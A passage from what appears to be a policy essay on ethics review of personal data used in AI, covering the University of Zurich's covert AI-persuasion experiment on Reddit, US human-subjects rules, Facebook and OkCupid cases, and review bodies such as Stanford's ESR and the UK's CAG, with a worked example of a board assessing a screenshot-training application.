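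Latvia's objection raises a different problem, which is that the law could favor AI over other ways of doing the same task. If an insurer ranks claims with a formula that its staff wrote by hand, the GDPR's ordinary rules apply. If it produces the same ranking from the same records with an AI model, it could also rely on Article 88bis. The people in the records face at least as much risk when the insurer uses AI, so it is hard to see why the law should be more permissive in that case. Japan's exception mostly avoids this problem because it covers statistics of any kind, with or without AI.

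ETUCE fears that education companies would train products on data that schools collected for teaching. The purpose limitation rule would still apply to these companies. But pupils usually cannot choose their school's software, and a clause that encourages companies to test what the law allows puts the burden of objecting on pupils and their parents. Spain wanted to keep that burden on companies by requiring them to justify using real data and then anonymise it.

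Permitting data use by purpose seems to work better when the law defines the purpose narrowly. Correcting bias is a specific task, so an auditor can ask whether the developer needed people's ethnicity to do it, and the developer must delete the data when the task is done. Creating statistics is a broader purpose, but someone can test the result for information about individuals. "Development and operation" of AI allows neither check, because it includes almost anything a company might do with a model for as long as the model is in use.

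## The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Data protection laws tend to treat scientific research more leniently than commerce, partly because an ethics committee is supposed to examine it first. In April 2025, the moderators of a debating forum on Reddit revealed that researchers linked to the University of Zurich had spent four months posting AI-written arguments there under invented identities. The researchers had tailored some replies to traits that a model inferred from users' past posts. An ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as much as possible but could not require it, and they did not disclose the experiment until it was over.

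### How the experiment worked

The forum, r/ChangeMyView, has almost 4 million members. Someone posts an opinion, invites others to argue against it, and awards a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. Deltas are public, so researchers can count them as a measure of persuasion. The team's anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how its system handled each new post:

1. A model discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023.
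2. The system assigned each remaining post at random to one of three kinds of reply.
3. Language models wrote 16 candidate replies, and another model chose between them in a knockout tournament.
4. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content, and one of the team's accounts posted it after a delay of at least ten minutes.

For generic replies, the models were given only the post. For personalised replies, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the instructions told this model that the users had given informed consent, so it need not worry about their privacy. None of the users had consented. For the third kind, called "community aligned", the team further trained a model on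 past comments that had won deltas, so the forum's most persuasive members supplied training data for a system that would pose as a member.

The accounts also invented life stories. *META* (2025), the CMV Mod Team's announcement to members, lists the personas of a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Reddit later let the moderators release 1,532 of the AI comments, from 33 accounts. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) found that 43% of these comments claimed a social, professional or personal identity, and that 65% appealed to first-hand experience that the model could not have had.

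### What the researchers reported

| Kind of reply | Share that won a delta | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human replies | 3% | 2–3% |

The AI replies therefore won deltas three to six times as often as human ones. The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, leaving out posts that were later deleted, which could have inflated the rates. If the three groups were about equal in size, the analysed posts produced about 70 deltas (478 × the average rate of 14.6%). Even if none of the deleted posts would have produced a delta, the overall rate would be 6.6% (70 ÷ 1,061), more than twice the human rate. The Decoder instead reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or 7.7%.

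These figures do not separate the model's skill at arguing from the effect of false testimony, because the accounts used invented identities. A reader may accept an argument about sexual assault because a survivor seems to be making it.

The gap between personalised and generic replies was about one percentage point, far too small to distinguish from chance with so few posts. The team gained no measurable advantage from profiling people without their knowledge, which was the part of the design that most needed justification.

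### What the ethics committee had advised

The researchers applied to the ethics committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences in April 2024. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, their project was about using AI to reduce polarisation in "value-based political discourse", and only one of its four studies involved AI accounts in online forums. The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging" and told the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules.

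The researchers ignored at least the last two recommendations, which they were free to do. Swiss law requires ethics approval mainly for research on diseases and the human body, so the faculty committee's review of a study of political argument was only advisory. According to the moderators, the team also switched from the values-based arguments it had described to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. The committee had asked whether participants would be informed, but nobody asked whether it was acceptable to profile people to persuade them, because that was not yet the plan.

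It is also unclear whether the university was responsible for the study. In Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university says that the lead researcher left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards, so the researchers were responsible. But the team gave the moderators a Zurich approval number, and the faculty committee issued the principal investigator a formal warning. An approval gives participants very little protection if a researcher can keep using it after leaving and the university disclaims the work.

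### The complaint and the outcome

The team contacted the moderators in March 2025 and asked to inform the forum's members. It argued that people on r/ChangeMyView ask for arguments against their views, that a researcher had checked every comment, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's ban on undisclosed AI. Telling users would have ruined the experiment, since its purpose was to learn how people respond to accounts they do not suspect are AI.

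The moderators complained to the university. They wanted an apology, an internal review, stronger oversight of AI experiments, and a rule that researchers get moderators' permission before interacting with users. They also asked the university to advise against publication. The committee's chair replied that the committee could not legally prevent publication. The university argued that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the project offered important insights and the risks were minimal.

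After the moderators told members about the experiment on 26 April, Reddit banned the accounts used in it, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, announced formal legal demands. The Atlantic's article *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025) took its title from a comment by Amy Bruckman, who studies online communities at the Georgia Institute of Technology. One of the researchers told a colleague that they were receiving dozens of death threats. The team apologised and decided not to publish. The university's ethics committee promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before future experiments.

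Zurich's data protection commissioner, Dominika Blonski, was concerned about the profiling but had not opened a formal investigation when she spoke to Swissinfo. The university does not appear to have announced the outcome of its inquiry, nor Reddit the outcome of its legal demands.

### When US rules require consent

The Common Rule sets out the reasoning in more detail than the faculty committee's advice. It did not apply in Zurich, but many American universities follow it even where they don't have to. Under the rule, an institutional review board (IRB) has to decide whether a project involves human subjects, whether it is exempt, and whether the board can waive consent.

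A living person is a human subject if a researcher intervenes or interacts with them and studies the resulting information. Intervention includes manipulating someone's surroundings for research purposes. A living person is also a human subject if a researcher obtains, uses, studies or generates identifiable private information about them without any contact.

Private information is either information about behaviour in a setting where people can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording them, or information that they gave for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect to stay unpublished, such as a medical record. A search on a pharmacy's website would probably qualify, but a post on an open forum usually would not. Private information is identifiable if the researcher knows, or could readily find out, whose it is. This is narrower than the GDPR's test, which also considers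 whether other people could identify the person. Federal agencies are supposed to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years, and they have reason to do so because AI agents can name the people who wrote pseudonymous posts.

By these definitions, the people who received the Zurich team's replies were human subjects, even though their posts were public, because the team intervened. A university laboratory that downloads the same posts to train a model would probably have no human subjects. Jaidka and Ahmed likewise treated their analysis of the released AI comments as exempt from IRB review.

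Some research on human subjects is exempt from most of the rule. One exemption covers secondary research, which uses information originally collected or produced for another purpose, if the identifiable private information is publicly available. The researcher doesn't have to remove names. The rule does not define "publicly available", and read literally, the exemption might even cover medical records that a hacker posted online.

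Another exemption covers brief, harmless behavioural experiments on adults, but only if they agree in advance. If the researchers intend to mislead them, the participants must also agree to that. The Zurich team could not have used this exemption. It would have needed a waiver, which has five conditions:

| Condition for waiving consent | The Zurich experiment |
|---|---|
| The research involves no more than minimal risk | Disputed; the university called the risks minimal |
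| It could not practicably proceed without the waiver | The team's strongest argument |
| If it uses identifiable private information, it needs that information in identifiable form | Probably irrelevant, because the posts were public |
| The waiver does not harm subjects' rights or welfare | Doubtful, because the forum's rules promised no undisclosed AI |
| Where appropriate, subjects receive information afterwards | The team offered this, through the moderators |

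Minimal risk means no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. Everyday deception should not set this standard, even though the team could have argued that Reddit users already encounter liars and bots every day, because researchers could then do to people whatever a platform's worst users already do. An IRB might reasonably have approved generic replies about housing prices, but it is much harder to see how one could have approved an account posing as a rape survivor and replying to people who might have been assaulted themselves.

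The waiver conditions also concern only individual subjects. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, worried that members would stop trusting that they were talking to people, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). That harm would affect everyone who uses the forum, including people who never saw an AI comment, and the conditions don't obviously cover it.

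### Who the rules do not cover

The Common Rule covers research that a participating federal agency conducts or funds. The Food and Drug Administration has similar rules for trials of drugs and medical devices, whoever pays for them. A company that experiments on its users with its own money usually falls outside both sets of rules. Even a federally funded test might not count as research, which the Common Rule defines as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A company can say that its test doesn't meet this definition because it only wants to know which version of its chatbot keeps people talking longer.

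Maryland is an exception, because a 2002 state law extends the federal requirements to all research on people there, regardless of funding. Few other states have a comparable law. In 2014 the law professors James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry argued that the Maryland law covered experiments by Facebook and the dating site OkCupid.

OpenAI had also used r/ChangeMyView to test how persuasive its models were, but it worked from a downloaded copy of the forum. The moderators considered this design more ethical because OpenAI did not experiment on members without their knowledge. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), condemned the Zurich study but thought it likely that companies were running many more unethical AI experiments with even less oversight. It did not say how many, and outsiders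 have no way to count them, whereas the Zurich experiment became public because the researchers disclosed it.

### Facebook's emotional contagion study

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their news feeds. For some users, each friend's post that contained positive words had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out whenever they loaded the feed. For others, Facebook did the same with posts that contained negative words. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in June 2014.

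People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words themselves, a drop of about 0.1 percentage points, or one word in every thousand. Participants wrote fewer than 200 words each that week on average, so that is roughly one fewer positive word for every six people. The researchers pointed out that even a tiny effect adds up on a platform as large as Facebook.

Under the Common Rule, altering someone's news feed to study their mood is an intervention, so a federally funded university team would have needed consent or a waiver. Facebook had no such obligation. Hancock worked at Cornell University, whose IRB considered only his part in the work. It concluded that he was not directly engaged in human research, because Facebook had run the experiment and he had access only to the results. The IRB may have read the rule correctly, but its decision meant that nobody was responsible for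 asking whether Facebook should have manipulated the feeds.

The paper on Facebook's experiment claimed that users had given informed consent by accepting the company's data use policy. Forbes then reported that the policy did not mention research until May 2012, four months after the experiment. The journal added an expression of concern, saying that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

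The bioethicist Michelle Meyer defended Facebook, arguing that an IRB could properly have waived consent because the risk was small and Facebook's software was already choosing which posts people saw. In 16 studies with 5,873 participants, she and her colleagues later found that people often object to an experiment comparing two policies even when they would accept either policy imposed on everyone without a test. If companies can change a feed freely but face outrage for measuring the effect, they have a reason to stop measuring, or at least to stop publishing. This is a good argument against condemning every comparison, but it doesn't explain why Facebook told nobody afterwards. Facebook could have notified every participant through their account, which is much harder for researchers studying Reddit users.

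### The OkCupid profiles

In May 2016 a small group led by Emil Kirkegaard, then a student at Aarhus University in Denmark, published a dataset of nearly 70,000 OkCupid users. It included usernames, ages, locations, sexual orientations and answers to thousands of the site's questions, some of them about sex and drugs. The group had not asked the users or OkCupid for permission. It argued in its paper that the data were already public and that the release merely presented them in a more useful form. Kirkegaard also replied that the data were already public when someone asked on Twitter whether he had anonymised them.

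This was only partly true. The internet ethics scholar Michael Zimmer noted that the group had collected profiles through an OkCupid account. OkCupid let users hide their profiles from anyone who was not logged in, so the dataset probably included some hidden profiles. The site hosting the dataset removed it after OkCupid made a copyright complaint, and the university said that Kirkegaard had not acted on its behalf.

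No committee reviewed the project in advance. If a federally funded American team had done the same, it might well have escaped review too. If an IRB regarded the profiles as public, they would not be private information, and there would be no human subjects. If it decided that people had written them only for potential partners, the team could still claim the exemption for publicly available information, since anyone could open an account. Both routes depend on how the researcher got the data, and neither requires anyone to consider how the people in the profiles would be affected once a stranger could search all of them in one table by town and sexual orientation. A woman who was open about her bisexuality only to other members might be exposed to her employer if he or she recognised a username the woman used elsewhere.

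### What users expect of researchers

The Common Rule's definition of private information depends on what people can reasonably expect, and surveys suggest that researchers and users expect different things. In a survey of 268 Twitter users that Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes published in 2018, about three in five had not known that researchers used public tweets, and nearly two thirds thought researchers should not do so without permission. Many said their answer depended on who was doing the study and what it was about.

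In a British survey by Matthew Williams and colleagues, published in 2017, 84% of 564 Twitter users had little or no concern about university researchers using their posts. But about 80% expected researchers to ask before quoting them in a publication, and more than 90% wanted to remain anonymous. These results are compatible, because someone may not mind having their posts analyzed along with millions of others but object to being quoted in a journal, where readers can search for the quote and find the account. Neither survey used a random sample, and both predate the training of large language models on social media posts, so they are at best a rough guide to what people expect now.

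Researchers seldom submit such uses of data to an ethics committee. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 study in which only 13.9% of the papers based on Reddit data mentioned an IRB or something similar. It also describes a paper whose authors had reported obtaining ethical approval but retracted it because it had distressed the community they studied.

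The moderators accept researchers observing data but object to them manipulating members, and they are happy to give data to researchers who approach them first. This distinction closely matches the one in the Common Rule. But most of Fiesler and Proferes's survey respondents objected even to observation, and moderators cannot consent on behalf of each member whose data they hand over.

### Whether requiring consent would prevent valuable research

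Some studies would fail if participants knew about them. Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, psychologists who study misinformation, argue in an article quoted by Swissinfo that people may behave differently once they know that what they read could be misleading. They therefore accept some deception about a study's purpose, as long as participants know they are in a study and agree to the use of their data. The Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst also says that researchers must inform participants even if the risks are low, because taking part is a service to science (Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025)).

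Studies with consenting participants have answered much of what the Zurich team wanted to know. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers and champion debaters in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who had agreed to take part but did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), models argued for conspiracy theories. MIT's review committee considered the study exempt, but the researchers still obtained consent, warned participants that the model might be inaccurate, and corrected the false claims afterwards, which reversed the effect on participants' beliefs. The Zurich team could not offer this remedy to Reddit readers because it had never enrolled them.

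The team was right, however, that artificial settings can mislead. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 participants, some of whom used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 produced by a single openly persuasive conversation. Researchers who relied only on staged conversations would have greatly overestimated the danger. But Kalla got this result with a chatbot built for the study, without entering a community that had banned AI.

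A few experiments probably do need a full waiver. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), Oda, Makovi and colleagues gave small awards to Reddit users from accounts that looked either human or automated. The experiment began in April 2025, the month the Zurich study became public. An award would hardly have felt like praise if people had known it was part of an experiment, and the London School of Economics approved the design without informed consent. The researchers avoided forums and posts on sensitive subjects and sent only a friendly line or two. However, the "human" accounts were automated, and their compliments were unrelated to what the recipient had written. The awards did not make people more active, and those presented as given by a bot through a lottery seemed to make them less active. Oda and colleagues decided that collecting more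 data would be ethically problematic because the awards did not appear to benefit recipients. They plan to explain the experiment in a public Reddit post, which many recipients may never see.

Researchers who cannot ask every user for consent can still ask a forum's moderators, and the Zurich committee now intends to require this in some form. The moderators of r/ChangeMyView said they would have refused this study. The team would then have lost its preferred setting, but an expected refusal is a poor reason to waive consent, because it means the people concerned would probably object.

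## What a review body for AI data would need to decide

Several kinds of body already review uses of personal data before they start, but they differ in who sits on them and whether they can block a use. The Zurich ethics committee could advise the Reddit researchers but not stop them. Meta told its employees that the recording of their screens had passed a privacy review, but those who asked to see the review did not receive a completed one. None of the existing kinds of body was designed to follow personal data from the people it describes, through a training set, to the answers of a finished model.

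### Impact assessments

In the EU, the company that wants to use the data normally carries out the review itself. The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any use that is likely to put people at high risk. Regulators list nine warning signs, including sensitive data, large scale, combined datasets, vulnerable people and new technology. Under their guidance, a use that shows two of these signs usually needs a DPIA. Most AI training on personal data would show at least two.

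The EDPB's *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026), a consultation draft, sets out what a company should record: the data, the purpose, the legal basis, evidence that no less intrusive method would work, and the likelihood and severity of each risk. According to the EDPB's explainer, the company must include risks that exist "even if everything works exactly as designed", as well as leaks and break-ins. The regulators also warn that a very severe harm can be unacceptable even if it is unlikely. Suppose a dataset covers 50 million people, and each has a one in a million chance of having their address revealed to a violent former partner. The risk to any one person looks negligible, but about 50 people would have their address revealed in this way.

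The company then rejects the project, approves it with or without conditions, or consults the regulator. It must consult the regulator if the risks remain high and it still wants to go ahead. The regulator has eight weeks to answer, or fourteen in complex cases, and can forbid the project.

A senior manager, such as the chief executive, signs the assessment. The company's data protection officer gives advice, and the company should seek the views of the people concerned or explain why it did not. Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB Publish Template DPIA* notes that companies will not have to use the regulators' format. Companies do not have to publish their assessments, so outsiders cannot count how many projects an assessment has stopped or changed.

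### Boards inside companies

In *Consumer Subject Review Boards* (2013), Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, proposed that companies borrow from research ethics when they experiment on their customers. Each company doing this on a large scale would create a small committee of employees trained in different fields, such as law and engineering. The committee would work from principles that the government or industry had published in advance. It would fast-track projects clearly meant to help customers and examine others more closely, such as a study of how many adverts a cinema audience will tolerate before demanding refunds.

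Calo called his proposal a thought experiment and did not say whether the committee could veto a project. He expected companies to try to game it, but thought they had reasons to take part, because a committee could warn them of scandals and the Federal Trade Commission might treat companies with good committees more leniently. After the row over Facebook's emotional contagion study, he said the company would have fared better with fixed criteria and a record of why it had approved the experiment, according to Stanford CIS's *Not all creepy*.

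Some companies already have similar internal reviews. Microsoft's research division has run an ethics review programme since 2013. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, praise it for considering effects on communities and societies, which they say is rare. Facebook also set up an internal review process after its experiment. Neither company publishes enough for outsiders to know how often its reviewers reject projects.

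### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Bernstein and his colleagues built the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) at Stanford and tied it to research funding. The university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) chooses the proposals it would like to fund, but does not release the grant until the researchers have completed the review. The researchers write a short statement of the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explain how the project's design deals with each risk.

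Two academics from different fields read each proposal and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel, which has included philosophers, historians, doctors and computer scientists, meets to discuss the most worrying cases. It can approve a project, ask the researchers to respond, or recommend refusal, but HAI makes the final decision.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported every proposal. One team wanted to build sensors that detect stress at work. It had promised to take privacy seriously, and the panel asked which design features would protect it. The researchers' first answer covered how they would protect the data but not what an employer might do with the finished product. They finally promised to explain the privacy features,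 and why they matter, in every paper about the project.

Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey, and 58% of them said the review had influenced their project's design. All were willing to go through it again. If the review influenced none of the 12 projects that did not reply, the share would fall to about 38% (0.58 × 23 ÷ 35). Of the 16 researchers interviewed, only four could name a concrete change they had made, although six others, whose projects had barely started, expected the review to shape their work.

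The trial had no control group, and nobody measured the researchers' attitudes beforehand. Some researchers had applied partly because of the review. The evidence that researchers will accept such a review is therefore better than the evidence that it prevents harm. The panel raised new issues on 26 of the 35 small projects. But it raised the use of public data without its authors' knowledge on only two projects, and no research team mentioned it. A panel with a broad remit may need a specific instruction to check where the data came from.

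In *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics*, Waeiss, Huang and colleagues (2024) drew on five years of running the review to urge the US National Science Foundation to promote something similar. Stanford HAI still asks for a one-page ESR statement with each seed grant application (*2026 Seed Grants*).

### The Confidentiality Advisory Group

The UK's Confidentiality Advisory Group (CAG) has the most direct experience of the question that AI developers raise, because every application it sees is for identifiable patient information without consent. It has up to 30 members. Some are doctors, researchers or specialists in data law, and others are lay people with experience as patients or carers. According to the Health Research Authority's *Information for potential Confidentiality Advice Group members*, they review about 150 applications a year and consider four points:

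- why the applicant cannot ask for consent or use anonymised data
- whether the benefit to patients in general outweighs the intrusion
- whether the applicant has tested the idea on patients and the public
- how the applicant will notify patients and let them opt out

The group only advises. The Health Research Authority, a public body, decides on research applications, and the health secretary decides on all others. If either approves an application, the people named in it can use the records for the stated purpose without breaching confidentiality.

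The advice can still be demanding. In the Confidentiality Advisory Group's *March 2025 Sub Committee CAG minutes* (2025), one project had only provisional support until the applicant produced a plan for notifying patients. The notice had to explain that the project would use their information without consent, state the legal basis, and give an email address and telephone number. Outsiders know about such conditions because the group publishes its minutes and a register of requests, as Freeguard points out in *How can we ensure public data is shared in the public interest?* That makes the group's work easier to judge than a company's impact assessment, though readers can't tell from the minutes whether patients were better off. The group's remit also leaves a gap, because it would normally exclude a project like Foresight, which used coded records.

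### Recent guidance for IRBs

American institutional review boards (IRBs) have been adapting their procedures to AI without waiting for new laws. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) leaves it to policymakers to consider whether the Common Rule adequately protects people whose identifiable information developers use to build AI.

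The *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), from the MRCT Center, a research centre on clinical trials, suggests that review boards ask whether data are "linkable", meaning that someone could trace them to a person by combining datasets. It also tells boards to check the terms on which the data were first collected, and whether people understood how others might reuse their public posts.

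Since August 2025, the University of Washington's IRB has reviewed some AI research on de-identified data that previously needed no review, because someone could re-identify the patients. The university's guidance covers projects led by its medical school that use the medical system's patients or data. The board approves only one stage of development at a time, so a team that has permission to explore an idea must come back before testing the model and again before using it in a clinical study. Marymount University's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* requires IRB review of all AI research, whether or not it involves human subjects.

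### An application to work through

Suppose a company makes a desktop app that helps 500,000 people manage household bills and appointments. It wants to train an assistant that can pay a bill or move an appointment when someone asks aloud. It asks a review body, which has the power to refuse, for 100 million screenshots and 10 million voice clips, or 200 screenshots and 20 clips per user. The app would capture the whole screen while it is open, and record for ten seconds whenever someone speaks to it. The company plans to turn the recording on by default, mention it in the privacy policy and keep everything for five years.

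The order of the board's decisions matters. If it started with consent, it would probably consider only the users, because it would not yet have identified the other people in the recordings.

### Who and what the recordings contain

The screenshots show the users' bills, but also emails from friends, a landlord's bank details and a child's dental appointment. The voice clips pick up whoever else is in the room. If 8% of clips contain another person's voice, and the clips are independent of each other, the share of users who record somebody else at least once is:

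1 − 0.92²⁰ ≈ 81%

Even if each clip has only a small chance of capturing a bystander, most users would record at least one across all their clips. The board therefore cannot treat these recordings as rare accidents for the company to deal with later.

The board next has to decide what someone could infer from the data. A bill from a fertility clinic is health data, and a membership fee may reveal a person's trade union. A voice can suggest someone's age, where they grew up and sometimes an illness, and software can make a template from it that identifies the speaker. Even if the company has no interest in any of this, the board should ask what a curious employee, a thief or a later owner could learn. In the EU, the health data alone would probably mean the company needs explicit consent.

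### Notice and consent

When people signed up, the company told them in its privacy policy that it used data "to improve our services". Few readers would take that to mean the company would record their desktops and living rooms. The board therefore has no good reason to let the company use anything it recorded before it gave clearer notice.

The company can ask users for consent on screen, because each has an account. Their consent is freely given only if those who refuse keep every feature of the app. The board should also review any payment or discount offered in return. Some people use a budgeting app because they are short of money, and a large discount could push them into sharing recordings they would rather keep private.

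The company cannot ask bystanders for consent, and a user can't consent for a friend who wrote to her or a neighbour who came in while she was speaking. The company must therefore avoid recording these people or remove their data before it trains a model.

### Whether less data would do

Screenshots can also contain secrets such as passwords, card numbers and passport scans. If 0.5% of the 100 million screenshots contain one, a filter that catches 98% of those 500,000 would still leave 10,000 in the training set. To leave fewer than 100, the filter would have to catch more than 99.98%.

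Collecting less is easier. The company could generate most of its examples from invented bills in dummy accounts, and use real screens only for the unusual layouts and mistakes that invented ones leave out. Meta's technology chief conceded after recording nearly all its US staff that variety mattered far more than volume. Suppose that 10% of users volunteer and the company takes 40 screenshots from each. Suppose also that capturing only the app's own window, without emails or other programs, cuts the share of screenshots with a secret to a tenth:

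| Plan | Screenshots | Containing a secret | Left after a 98% filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 100 million | 500,000 | 10,000 |
| Volunteers only | 2 million | 10,000 | 200 |
| Volunteers, app window only | 2 million | 1,000 | 20 |

The board also needs to know whether the filter catches 98% of secrets. Checkers could look through a random sample of the screenshots it passed. If a fraction r of those screenshots contain secrets, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is about e^(−rn), which falls below 5% when rn is about 3. To be reasonably sure that fewer than one in 10,000 contains a secret, they would have to check 30,000 screenshots and find no secrets. Checking them would take 83 hours at ten seconds each, and would expose people's screens to more strangers.

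A cheaper test is to put 1,000 fake cards and passwords into invented screenshots and count how many the filter misses. A filter that catches 98% should miss about 20. But fake secrets may be tidier than real ones, so the board might also inspect a small sample of real screens from people who have agreed to it.

Voice clips are harder to filter, because removing one voice from a recording often leaves traces of it. Paid speakers could record the same requests alone, and the company could add background noise afterwards. These recordings would probably be good enough for an assistant that only has to recognise a few dozen household tasks.

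### Access and what the model may reveal

Meta's leak involved a processed copy of the recordings, so the board should apply its access rules to every copy. It should know the name of everyone who can open one, and contractors who label the screenshots should see only those that have passed the filter.

The company can test whether the model memorises secrets by planting some. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues described the method in *The Secret Sharer* in 2019. Before training, the developer inserts a random code into the data. After training, it ranks every possible code by how likely the model is to produce it, and calculates:

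exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the planted code)

There are a million six-digit codes. If the planted code ranks first among them, its exposure is about 20, and the model has clearly memorised it. If the model has learned nothing about the code, its rank will typically be around 500,000 and its exposure about 1. The board could forbid release if a planted code ranks in the top 1,000, which would happen by chance to only about one code in 1,000. A bad result is a strong reason to stop, but a good one would not prove that the model is safe, since an attacker may find a better way to extract data.

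### Withdrawal and expiry

The company can delete a volunteer's recordings only if it can find them, which Meta said it could not do. The board should prefer labeling each volunteer's recordings with a code and storing the key that links codes to volunteers separately. This makes the data somewhat easier to trace to a person, but without it volunteers have little ability to withdraw their recordings.

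If 1% of the 50,000 volunteers leave each month, about 5,700 will have left after a year (50,000 × (1 − 0.99¹²)). Retraining the model each time someone leaves would be unrealistic, but the company could train a new version every six months without the recordings of anyone who has left, and retire the old one. Both the MRCT Center and the University of Washington want people to know before they join that their data may stay in use after they withdraw. The volunteers should therefore also be told how long their recordings may stay in use after they leave.

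Approval should end on a fixed date, or earlier if the project changes. The company should also have to return to the board if there is a new purpose, a new kind of data, a new recipient, a leak, or a sale like Character.AI's.

### The decision

The board refuses the application as submitted and approves a smaller project on these conditions:

1. The company records only adults who say yes on a screen with neither answer selected in advance. People who refuse keep every feature.
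2. The app captures only its own window, skips entries about other people, and collects no more than 2 million screenshots. The company uses nothing that it recorded earlier.
3. The company collects no voice clips from users' homes. It pays adult speakers to record alone, and does not use their clips to generate speech.
4. An outside tester plants 1,000 fake secrets, and the filter must catch at least 98% of them before training starts.
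5. Only named staff can open the recordings or any copy, and the company passes them to no one else.
6. The company returns with the results of the memorisation test before it releases the model.
7. It deletes a volunteer's recordings within 30 days of a request and retires any model trained on them within six months.
8. Approval ends after 12 months, or at once if the purpose, the data, the recipients or the owner changes.

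About 20 secrets would probably still get through, along with some entries about people other than the volunteers. The board accepts this because the volunteers know about the risk, few people can open the files, and the model has to pass a test before anyone outside can use it. A stricter board could reasonably insist on using only invented data, particularly because the other people in the entries have not agreed to the risk.

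### Are boards too slow?

AI developers change their data far more often than a psychologist designs an experiment. Eto, Miller and Lifson (2026) write that traditional IRBs struggle to keep pace with AI, which delays their risk assessments and leaves gaps in them. David Magnus, one of the ESR's founders, said the biggest challenge was scaling up the ESR, according to the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A*.

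Most applications do not need a full discussion. Stanford's panel passed 25 of its 35 small projects without asking for a response. The CAG meets about every two weeks, so 150 applications a year come to roughly six per meeting, and members decide some routine ones by email, based on precedent. If a company made 1,000 changes to its training data in a year and 90% matched an earlier decision, a board that met every two weeks would have about four left to discuss at each meeting. Somebody independent would have to check a sample of the 90%, because otherwise the company could label everything routine.

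Software may help the board screen applications. *EthicAlly* (2025) describes a prototype that uses a language model to write a structured ethics report on a research proposal. Its prompt includes a disclaimer that the report cannot replace human oversight. Such a tool could flag an application that doesn't mention bystanders before the board reviews it.

Reviewing later would be quicker for developers, but by then it is often too late to change the data. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) reports that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rejected one paper on ethical grounds in 2021 and accepted several others conditionally. Conference review comes late because researchers have usually trained the model by the time they submit a paper.

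### Are boards captured by their institutions?

Every body described here depends to some degree on the institution it reviews. A company's own executive signs its impact assessment, and Calo's committee would consist of employees. At Stanford, academics judge their colleagues' projects, and the panel gives its first comments anonymously to avoid damaging relationships between colleagues.

Adding outsiders to a review body helps only as long as the company listens to them. In 2019 Axon, which makes body cameras for police, followed its outside ethics board's advice not to put face recognition on them. In 2022 most of the board opposed a trial of drones armed with Tasers, but Axon announced a plan to put such drones in schools. Nine members resigned, and the company paused the project. The resignations succeeded where the board's advice had failed, but members who have resigned cannot use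 the same threat against a later project.

A better protection is to give the board control over something the institution needs, as Stanford does with grants. A company could require the board's approval before engineers get access to the servers that hold the data. Publishing the board's decisions also makes them harder to ignore quietly. The CAG cannot overrule a minister, but anyone can compare its published advice with what the minister then does. A company could reasonably withhold trade secrets and security details while still publishing the board's conditions and the number of projects the board had refused.

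### Can boards see harm to groups?

Under US regulations, IRBs are not supposed to consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". A board following this rule could protect each volunteer in the budgeting app's project without asking whether lenders might later use the assistant to identify households in financial trouble, including people who may have contributed no data.

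This limits what IRBs may consider, but a board is able to notice harms to particular groups. Stanford's panel, which has the opposite instruction, raised them in its comments on 11 of the 35 small projects, more often than any other issue. Another form of the objection is that harm to a group is hard to predict, and a panel could use it to block research that its members dislike on political grounds. The ESR avoids this by asking researchers to reduce the harm and refusing projects only as a last resort. But it has supported every project in its published trial, so it is hard to tell whether this approach works well or is merely lenient.

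For the budgeting app, the board could add two conditions that are specific enough to check. The company could not sell the assistant to lenders, and would have to test it with older users and people with strong regional accents.

### Can boards follow reused datasets?

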